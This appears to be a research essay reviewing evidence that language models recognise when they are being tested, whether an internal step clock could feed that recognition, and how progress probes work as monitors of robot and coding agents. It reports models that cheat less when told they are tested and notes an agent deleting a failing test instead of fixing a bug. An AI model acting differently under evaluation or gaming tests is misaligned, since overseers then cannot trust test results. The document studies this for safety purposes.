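Frontier models sometimes write in their reasoning that they are being tested. Willison (2025) quotes Anthropic as saying that it withheld full results from a set of three extreme scenarios because Claude Haiku 4.5 had shown clear signs of recognising them all as tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) tracks a broader behaviour, "metagaming", in which a model reasons about how it will be graded or rewarded. In a separate post, OpenAI warns that such reasoning may not stay readable in the chain of thought as training continues. Even when it is readable, a model's failure to mention a test is weak evidence that it hasn't recognised one. In *Evaluation Awareness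 in Language Models* (2026), linear probes distinguished tests from real use in all six models studied, although more than 93.9% of the sampled answers got the lowest score for mentioning a test.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 compares two measures of whether the model recognises a test. The first uses probe directions derived from contrasts such as a prompt about "undergoing testing" and one about an ordinary conversation. The second is the model's own rating, given afterwards, of how likely it is that the session was a test. Both measures distinguished real coding sessions from wholly invented scenarios in which another model simulated the user and the tools, but they disagreed on more realistic tests. The probes could not identify tests built from real sessions. The model's ratings did somewhat better on those but failed on invented tasks that ran in a real coding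 environment. Part of the disagreement arises because the two measures scored the real transcripts used for comparison differently, but it is still a reason not to treat either measure as the model's settled view of its situation.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a simulated conversation in which a dependent user sought emotional support over many months of story time. Anthropic examined the model's activations with a tool that describes them in words. Nobody in the conversation mentioned grading, but the descriptions included terms such as "reward-model scoring example". The model's written reasoning did not mention that the scenario might be a roleplay or a test until much later, and then only briefly. A model generates the tool's descriptions, and they can be wrong. Anthropic chose mostly transcripts that its monitoring had already flagged, so the example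 is weak evidence of how common this is.

### From an episode clock to wider awareness

None of these studies measured elapsed time or progress. An episode clock could nonetheless feed into a model's conclusions about its circumstances if four premises hold:

1. The model has an internal variable for elapsed time, remaining time or progress.
2. The computation that draws conclusions about the model's circumstances has access to that variable.
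3. Tests and real use differ in how long episodes last or how they unfold, and the model has learned the difference.
4. The model's behaviour depends on what it concludes.

There is good evidence that such variables exist, at least for elapsed time. A probe can read an agent's step number almost perfectly, and language models get token position largely from their architecture. There is much less evidence for a progress variable that carries information beyond the step number and the text.

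No direct evidence supports the premise about access, and researchers do not appear to have edited a clock variable and then asked a model about its circumstances. Later layers of a transformer can in principle read whatever earlier layers have computed, so access would be easy to arrange. For example, the computation that decides on line breaks in Claude 3.5 Haiku can use the model's character count. But other computations may not use the same variable. In the work on the current year, verb tense and the stated year concern the same quantity in the same model, yet editing one barely changes the other.

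The premise about episode length also lacks direct evidence. It is plausible, because test designers usually cap the number of steps, and even a modest difference would be informative. Suppose that half of all tests and 80% of real sessions last at least 50 steps. A model that starts with even odds should, on reaching step 50, put the probability of a test at

0.5 / (0.5 + 0.8) ≈ 0.38

If no test runs past 100 steps, the probability that the model is in a test is zero at step 101. To infer this, the model would have to know its own step count and the distributions of test and deployment lengths, and nobody has shown that any model does.

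Length may have played a role in Anthropic's results for Sonnet 5, but the results don't establish that it did. Some of the tests that the probes failed to identify began with the start of a real session. They inherited the session's length, but also its files, tools and user's writing style, any of which could explain the failure. The months-long support conversation doesn't settle the question either, because Anthropic did not compare it with a shorter version.

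There is evidence that models behave differently when they conclude they are being tested, and it is strongest for the newest models. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, added one line to a task that tempts models to cheat, saying the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. The work took a few days and covered a single environment. The models were also told about the test, whereas the argument depends on them working it out themselves.

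cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, discusses a measure that covers unprompted cases. In 43% of audit transcripts from Claude Mythos 5.2, a judge model linked internal signs of test awareness to a concrete choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. As cheema points out, Anthropic gives little indication of how far the awareness changed those choices, or in which direction. For Sonnet 5, the company reports only "modest behavioral effects".

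Changes in behaviour can also have other causes. Nayan and colleagues gave 35 open models harmful requests, and the models complied 18.0% of the time. Adding that a grader would assess the response lowered this to 13.2%, and adding that the situation was real lowered it to 12.2%. If the models complied less because they thought they were being tested, the second remark should not have had this effect. Both remarks may simply have made the request sound more serious.

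### The case that a clock involves no self-knowledge

On the deflationary view, progress and clock variables are like the metal strip in an old thermostat, which bends as a room warms and switches off the heating at a set temperature. The strip tracks a fact about its surroundings and the device acts on it, but nobody would conclude that the thermostat knows what it is or where it is. On this view, calling progress and clock variables a form of awareness adds nothing to the description of what they track.

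The robot results fit this view well. π0.5 receives input only from the present moment, so its progress reading would be the same if the images and joint positions came from another robot's run. The reading lacks what Berglund and colleagues call the self-locating part of situational awareness.

Much of the language-model evidence is similar, in that the signals describe a text and a model can have them as a reader. Haiku's count works on lines that people wrote, and in *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success*, an agent's failures could be detected from other models' activations almost as well as from its own. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) defines its terms accordingly, using "evaluation awareness" only for information that distinguishes tests from deployment.

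Showing that a model uses its clock would not refute this view, because a thermostat also uses its metal strip. Therefore, even successful steering experiments, like those that moved Haiku's line breaks, cannot settle the question.

I think the deflationary view is right about the variables themselves, but it does not refute the argument from the four premises. A wall clock has no knowledge, but it is still useful to someone who knows they have a train to catch. Similarly, if a model already has the information that it is a model and that developers test models in short episodes, a plain step counter could supply the missing fact. The argument therefore depends on whether the rest of the model uses the counter when it reasons about itself.

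### Experiments that could decide between the views

One test is to change a model's internal estimate of its progress and see whether its stated estimate changes too. Suppose an agent at step 20 says that its task is 40% done. Researchers raise the internal estimate by 20 percentage points without changing the transcript, confirm that the change reaches later layers, and ask again. If the agent now says 60%, its stated estimate fully follows the internal one. If it still says 40%, it probably works out its answer from the transcript.

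In a similar experiment on test recognition, *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* reports that pushing activations along the evaluation direction made most of the models it steered mention being tested more often. Such a push might only make words like "test" more likely. An experiment on progress can control for this better, because researchers can ask for both the percentage done and the number of steps left. A push toward more progress should raise the first answer and lower the second by consistent amounts.

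The deflationary view also predicts that the variable will not distinguish the model's own work from anyone else's. Researchers could test this by giving an agent that has just begun its task the log of another agent's nearly finished task, then editing the variable. If the variable tracks the agent's own progress specifically, the edit should change the agent's estimate for its own task but not its estimate for the other agent's. If both estimates change together, the variable represents how finished tasks look in general.

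Stated estimates need this kind of check because they can be unreliable. For example, Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 gave some introspective answers that it appeared to treat internally as a scripted performance.

*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) studies a model trained to output a marker when it classifies its situation as an evaluation. Stating in the prompt that the scenario was not an evaluation brought the marker rate close to zero. Researchers could adapt this setup to test whether a model's internal clock affects that classification. They would train the model on tests that end by step 50 and real sessions that run to step 200, with the same kinds of task in both, then change its internal step count from 20 to 120 without changing the text. A drop in the marker rate would show that the clock had affected the classification. A null result would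 be weaker evidence, since edits to activations worked less well than prompts in the original study. A positive result would show only that such a link can form, because the training would have taught the model that real sessions run longer than tests. To show that the link also forms without this training, the same edit would have to change the classification in a model that had not received it.

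## Using progress signals to monitor agents

An estimate of task progress decoded from an agent's activations can help the agent's supervisors even if the agent never uses it. For example, a robot that has dropped a cup may keep moving its arm while a probe on its activations shows that the task has stopped advancing. A monitor can detect this by comparing the progress the probe decodes with the progress expected by that point in the run.

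### Measuring the lag

Bhardwaj and colleagues start from their linear probe for the fraction of an episode remaining. They also need μ, the average length of successful runs. A run of average length has 1 − t/μ of its time left at step t, so the lag is

lag(t) = p(t) − (1 − t/μ)

where p(t) is the probe's reading. The monitor raises an alarm the first time the lag exceeds a threshold. Running ahead of schedule never triggers it.

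Suppose successful runs last 100 steps on average. At step 60, the expected fraction remaining is 0.40. If the probe reads 0.75, the lag is 0.35.

Some properties of this monitor follow from the formula alone. The lag equals p(t) + t/μ − 1, where p(t) is the progress reading and t is the elapsed time. If the robot freezes, the reading stays the same and the lag grows by 0.01 per step. As long as the reading stays at or below 1, the lag cannot exceed t/μ, so a monitor with a threshold of 0.35 can't raise an alarm in the first 35 steps.

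A fast start delays the alarm further. If a run on course to finish in 60 steps gets stuck at step 50, the reading freezes at 0.17. The scheduled value at that step is 0.50, so the run is 0.33 ahead. The lag passes 0.35 only at about step 119, almost 70 steps after the robot got stuck.

### Corrupted camera images

In August 2026, Bhardwaj and colleagues tested the monitor on π0.5 in six simulated tasks. Partway through a run, they began adding noise, blur, a colour shift or black patches to the camera images while the policy kept running. They scored each run by its largest lag, and also scored each moment at which the policy planned new movements. They compared the monitor with SAFE, a small neural network that learns from labelled examples of good and bad runs. For the figures below, SAFE was trained on two kinds of corruption other than the one in the test.

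| Corruption | Lag, whole runs | SAFE, whole runs | Lag, single moments | SAFE, single moments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 0.963 | 0.879 | 0.938 | 0.862 |
| Blur | 0.977 | 0.908 | 0.994 | 0.846 |
| Colour shift | 0.950 | 0.854 | 0.750 | 0.811 |
| Occlusion | 0.948 | 0.934 | 0.802 | 0.858 |

These AUROCs measure how well a monitor detects corruption, not task failure. Bhardwaj and colleagues suggest that under a colour shift or occlusion, the policy still sees enough of the scene to keep advancing. A small lag in the progress reading may then be correct, but it counts as a miss. Blur may cause the opposite error, because it changes the probe's input and could distort the reading even while the task goes well. One could test this by blurring the recorded images of a successful run and seeing whether the monitor raises an alarm.

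SAFE did better than the lag monitor on new tasks. When the researchers left three of the six tasks out of training, SAFE scored 0.917 on whole runs of those tasks and 0.935 on single moments, while the lag monitor scored 0.851 and 0.833. The paper describes the lag monitor as the only detector whose single-moment score did not drop on new tasks, but in its table both versions of SAFE also improved. The tasks were new only to the lag monitor's probe, since the monitor still needs to know how long each task usually takes.

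### Failures in simulation and on real robots

The October 2026 follow-up, *Progress Probes P^2*, tested the same idea on actual failures. Bhardwaj and colleagues trained the probe only on successful runs and tested it on 600 simulated runs, half of which failed. They marked by hand when each failed run went wrong. They compared the probe with other methods, including FAIL-Detect, which flags unusual activations; two versions of FIPER, which flag unfamiliar images or uncertain actions; and the video model Robometer.

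| Monitor | Trained on failures | Whole runs | Single moments | Whole runs, new tasks | Single moments, new tasks | Milliseconds per reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress probe | No | 0.909 | 0.788 | 0.900 | 0.794 | 0.026 |
| SAFE, feedforward | Yes | 0.930 | 0.894 | 0.896 | 0.866 | 0.12 |
| SAFE, recurrent | Yes | 0.923 | 0.851 | 0.859 | 0.803 | 0.18 |
| FAIL-Detect, activations | No | 0.904 | 0.888 | 0.634 | 0.571 | 0.17 |
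| FIPER, images | No | 0.874 | 0.850 | 0.661 | 0.557 | 0.25 |
| FIPER, actions | No | 0.793 | 0.790 | 0.843 | 0.800 | 1.1 |
| Robometer | Yes | 0.779 | 0.666 | – | – | 550 |
| Robometer, fine-tuned | Yes | 0.922 | 0.830 | – | – | 550 |

The study's headline figure of 0.788 is the probe's score for single moments in simulation. Seven of the eleven rival versions in the full comparison scored higher, four of them without any failure data. A possible reason, based on the formula, is that the lag is still small just after something goes wrong. On whole runs, only three rivals beat the probe, and all three had trained on failures.

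The probe compares most favorably with the other methods on new tasks. Its score for whole runs barely changed, while the scores of detectors for unusual images or activations dropped sharply, presumably because much of a new task registers as unusual. The probe is also about 21,000 times faster than Robometer, which can produce only about two readings per second. It is only a tenth of a millisecond faster than SAFE, a difference that is unlikely to matter.

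With a threshold that allowed false alarms on 5% of successful runs, the progress monitor caught none of the failures by a quarter of the way through the episode, 19% by halfway and 64% by the end. The recurrent version of SAFE caught 11%, 37% and 72% at the same points. If a policy fails in 10% of runs, 1,000 runs contain 100 failures and 900 successes. The progress monitor would catch 64 of those failures and raise 45 false alarms, so about 41% of its alarms would be false.

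A probe that reads progress more accurately does not necessarily detect failures better. The probe on the fine-tuned Robometer read progress more accurately than the one on PaliGemma, but its AUROC for failures was 0.81, while the PaliGemma probe's was 0.88. The π0.5 probe scored 0.93 in this comparison.

On a real robot arm, the researchers tested six tasks with 20 runs each, again half of them failures. The scores for single moments were:

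| Task | Progress probe | FAIL-Detect, activations | Robometer, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack a block | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.63 |
| Put a knife in a bowl | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.56 |
| Lift a spoon off another | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Move a bag of candy | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Move a bag of coffee | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| Pour coffee beans | 0.26 | 0.74 | 0.53 |
| Average as reported | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
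| Mean of the six rows | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.70 |

The paper describes its figures as averages over the six tasks, but they do not match the scores for those tasks. The plain mean of those scores is higher for FAIL-Detect than for the progress probe. The averages for new tasks do match the scores, and the probe leads on those tasks, 0.81 to 0.69.

The scores on the coffee bean task are hard to explain. Bhardwaj and colleagues point out that a few spilled beans take up little of the image and may barely affect the activations. That could explain a score near 0.5, but not one of 0.26, or the rise to 0.84 when the probe had not been trained on this task. With ten failures per task, a few unusual runs can change the score a lot.

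### How much a clock explains

Robot evaluations usually end a run when it succeeds and let a failing one continue to the time limit, so failed runs last longer. This difference alone can make a lag monitor score well, even if its probe is useless. Suppose the probe always outputs 0.5 and the average successful run takes 100 steps. A successful run of 100 steps has a maximum lag of 0.5 and a failed run that lasts 200 steps has a maximum of 1.5, so the monitor would separate such runs perfectly.

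*EgoOddball* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested how well elapsed time alone can detect failures, using a clock that raises an alarm when a run has lasted longer than most successful ones. On a task of pushing a T-shaped block, the clock reached a balanced accuracy (the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes not flagged) of 0.971, compared with 0.712 for FIPER. In 816 new episodes with the robot policy GR00T, changing only the rule for ending a run raised the clock's score from 0.500 to 0.965. The clock did not significantly beat FIPER on a measure that rewards early alarms, because it cannot flag a failure early in a run.

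Li and colleagues also cite RESCUE, an earlier study in which a progress monitor's AUROC fell from 0.979 to 0.637 under a control for this effect. They control for it by comparing runs of the same task that are still in progress at the same step, which gives a clock an AUROC of exactly 0.5. A lag monitor's expected progress is also the same in all these runs, so the comparison tests only the probe's reading.

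Neither study by Bhardwaj and colleagues reports this comparison or a clock baseline, so part of their AUROC of about 0.9 on whole runs may come from run length. Timing could also inflate scores on single moments, because the moments after a failure tend to come late. The probe readings do affect the score, since probes on different models, all with the same clock term, scored from 0.61 to 0.93. But a poor probe may add noise to a good clock, so this range does not show how much a good probe adds.

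### Warnings just before a failure

A probe can learn to recognise the moments before a failure instead of measuring progress. Mahato and Ren (2026), in *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, ran the robot policy OpenVLA on five simulated tasks with part of the camera image blacked out, which cut its successes from 57 to 17 out of 100 runs. Within failed runs, a linear probe separated the last 15 steps before the logged failure from other steps with an AUROC of 0.972. The same probe, without refitting, scored 0.689 on runs with a jittering camera.

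The first figure probably overstates how well the probe would work on new runs. Mahato and Ren fitted and tested it on runs with the same tasks, starting positions and random seed. Also, when the software detected no specific mistake, such as a dropped object, it logged the timeout as the moment of failure. In those runs, the 15-step window always came at the end, so a step counter could be used to identify it too.

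A probe with a high AUROC can still give many false warnings, because few steps come just before a failure. Averaged over thresholds, only about 35% of the steps the probe flagged fell within the window. With the threshold set above 95% of readings on normal images, the probe still issued an average of 3.32 warnings per run on such images. Some of these warnings may have been justified, since 43 of 100 runs with normal images failed.

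### Hard tasks and bad runs

Monitors for language agents usually predict failure directly from the transcript or the activations. Researchers often score them with a pooled AUROC, which compares failed and successful runs from many tasks. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues show that this score is a poor measure of whether a monitor can recognise a run that is going wrong.

They give an example with two programming tasks from the Django project. An agent attempts each task ten times, solving the easy one nine times and the hard one once. A predictor that never looks at a run gives every attempt at the easy task a failure score of 0.1 and every attempt at the hard task 0.9. The ten failures and ten successes form 100 pairs:

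| Pair | Number | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| Failure on the hard task, success on the easy one | 81 | 81 |
| Failure on the easy task, success on the hard one | 1 | 0 |
| Both runs from the same task (tied scores) | 18 | 9 |

The pooled AUROC is 90/100, or 0.90. Within-task AUROC uses only pairs of runs by the same model on the same task, and here it is exactly 0.5. In general,

pooled = w × within + (1 − w) × cross

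where w is the share of pairs from the same task and model, and "cross" is the AUROC on all other pairs. In the example w is 0.18, but in the real datasets it was at most 0.07%. With so small a share, a monitor that perfectly separated good from bad attempts at the same task, but knew nothing about difficulty, would have a pooled AUROC of about 0.5003.

On 80,036 runs of a coding agent, a predictor that knew only how often each model failed each task had a pooled AUROC of 0.945 and a within-task AUROC of 0.5. Monitors that observed the early part of the run did little better than chance within a task:

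| Monitor | When it predicts | Within-task AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript features, Llama 3 agents | After 2 turns | 0.517 |
| | After 5 turns | 0.543 |
| | After 20 turns | 0.653 |
| Transcript features, Qwen3-Coder agent | After 2 to 20 turns | 0.494–0.501 |
| Automata, a published monitor | After 1 turn | 0.507 |
| EarlyEval, a published monitor | After 1 step | 0.49–0.52 |
| Activation probes, Qwen3.6 | Within 10 turns | 0.509 on average |
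| Activation probes, Laguna | Within 10 turns | 0.513 on average |

The last two rows come from the same runs as the study of programming horizons. The Laguna data contained enough repeated attempts to detect a within-task AUROC as low as about 0.554, so they rule out a strong early signal readable by a linear probe, but not a weak one. The signal grows later in a run and is clearer in weaker agents. Across 17 models, the weakest had a within-task AUROC of 0.832, while the two strongest had 0.444 and 0.490.

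*Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (Shi and Assunção, 2026) reports a similar result for seven newer coding models, including Claude Opus 4.6. Predictors that read the transcript had a pooled AUROC of about 0.62, compared with 0.92 for the failure rate of other models on the same task. Adding the transcript to a predictor that already used task difficulty and model identity made almost no difference. The transcript predictors read only text, so the result does not rule out a signal in the activations.

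*Doomed from the Start* (Ruan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) appears to contradict these findings. After a single round of a text-based crafting game, a probe on Qwen-2.5-7B's activations predicted failure with an AUROC of 0.86. Stopping the runs it flagged saved 60.2% of the tokens while preserving about 90% of the runs that would have succeeded. The probe was tested on tasks it had not trained on, but it may still have detected which kinds of task are hard for the agent. The researchers ran each task eight times, so they could check this by computing the AUROC within tasks, but they don't report it. The savings are useful either way, but if the probe mainly detects difficulty, screening tasks before starting them may take less compute.

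### When stopping a run pays

Stopping a run saves tokens but gives up the run's chance of success. Suppose an agent needs 40,000 more tokens to finish, and could use those tokens to solve 0.4 other tasks on average. Stopping is worthwhile only if the run's chance of success is below 40%. If 80% of such runs normally succeed, an alarm must be more than six times as common in failing runs as in successful ones to bring the chance of success below 40%.

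Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues replayed recorded runs under fixed token budgets and simulated monitors of different quality to find out how good a monitor has to be. With Laguna, stopping runs after five turns increased the number of tasks solved only if the monitor's within-task AUROC was at least about 0.84 with 10 million tokens, or about 0.93 with 5 million. The early monitors reached only 0.50 to 0.55. The smaller budget probably requires a better monitor because a good scheduler uses scarce tokens on tasks the agent usually solves, so any run it stops would probably have succeeded. On the Qwen3-Coder runs, even a perfect monitor did not help with budgets of 2 to 10 million tokens, though it did with 25 million.

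Choosing tasks well had a much larger effect. With 2 million tokens, Qwen3.6 solved 162 tasks when the scheduler used estimates of difficulty and token use, and 53 when it took the tasks in turn. The scheduler had each task's average token use from the full set of recorded runs, which would not be available for new tasks.

A monitor can also intervene without stopping the run, by issuing a warning or undoing the last action. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, tested both with a small language model that predicted failure with a pooled AUROC of 0.94. On a set of research questions, the interventions cut the success rate of the model MiniMax-M2.1 from 64% to 38.5% at best. If f is the agent's normal failure rate, r the share of failing runs that the intervention rescues and d the share of successful runs that it ruins, the change in the success rate is

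f × r − (1 − f) × d

In a pilot on household tasks, intervening rescued about 12% of the runs that would have failed (r) and derailed about 56% of those that would have succeeded (d), so it would raise the success rate only if the agent failed more than 82% of the time. The agent failed 89% of the time, and in the full test the largest statistically significant gain in success rate was 2.8 points. An agent that usually succeeds would need a far less disruptive intervention to benefit.

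### Failures without a lag, and lags without a failure

A lag monitor cannot detect steady progress towards the wrong goal. If a robot that should fetch an apple carries a pear at the normal pace, the probe reads 0.40 at step 60 and the lag is zero. This happened when Bhardwaj and colleagues swapped the fruit's name in π0.5's instruction.

How often this happens depends on the policy and the tasks. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency*, gave robot policies the instruction for another task in the same scene. On the LIBERO-Goal tasks, π0.5's success depended entirely on having the right instruction, so the policy can follow instructions where it has learned to rely on them. A coding agent can make the same kind of error by working steadily towards deleting a failing test when the user wanted the bug fixed.

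The monitor also raises alarms on slow runs that are going well. In a successful run of length T, a perfect probe outputs 1 − t/T, so the lag is t/μ − t/T and reaches T/μ − 1 at the end. With a threshold of 0.35, every successful run more than 35% longer than average sets off the alarm. If clearing a table takes 60 steps with few cups and 140 with many, and the average is 100, the threshold would have to be at least 0.40 to avoid false alarms on the long runs. Raising it that far would further delay alarms on the short runs.

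A monitor that compares the progress signal with its value 20 steps earlier would detect a stall without a schedule of expected progress. It would still need information about legitimate pauses, such as waiting for an oven.

Many jobs for language agents have no typical length. For example, μ is unknown for a bug that no agent has fixed before. Using an average over all repairs as μ would make every long job look late, and the lag would mostly measure elapsed time. The progress reading is also less reliable, since probes for t/T in reasoning models did only slightly better than an estimate from the token count.

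### What a long-running agent needs instead

A monitor can check which stages of a task are complete instead of estimating progress as a single fraction. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) divides a robot's task into phases, such as having grasped the bowl. To train its monitor, it marks a failure as starting at the earlier of two times: when the robot last drops the object, or when a fixed share of successful runs had reached the phase that this run never reaches. This method still relies on typical times, but a supervisor can see from the missing phase what went wrong. *RoboMonitor* (2026) trains a separate video model to predict the phase, failure and completion together, without reading the policy's activations.

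A monitor can use written evidence to track a language agent's progress. In *Aligning Progress and Feasibility* (2026), an agent's plan is a list of steps, each with a condition for finishing it. The progress monitor can advance only one step at a time, and it must quote a passage from a single observation that proves the condition has been met. Error messages and a bare "OK" do not count. A slow run can then continue as long as it produces new evidence. The method does not by itself detect a wrong goal, because an agent can meet every condition in a mistaken plan, so someone still has to check the plan against the original request.

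An accurate record of progress helps only if the agent acts on it. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) examines agents that repeat a booking they have already made. For the larger of two Qwen models, an always-correct checklist helped only partly, and a message from the user naming the step to take helped most.

For a coding agent, a monitor could record which tests pass after each edit and how many tokens the agent has used since the last new result. A probe would be worth adding if it predicted the outcomes of untested edits better than this record does.

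The monitor would also have to identify why the agent is struggling, because the right response depends on the cause. Shi and Assunção recommend stopping or asking a person when the task is too hard, switching models when the model is too weak, and retrying when a capable model has had a bad run. In a pilot with older Llama models, 42% of the variation in outcomes came from differences between runs of the same model on the same task, so retrying could turn many failures into successes. To test whether a monitor can identify bad runs, developers would have to run each task several times and compare the attempts at the same step.
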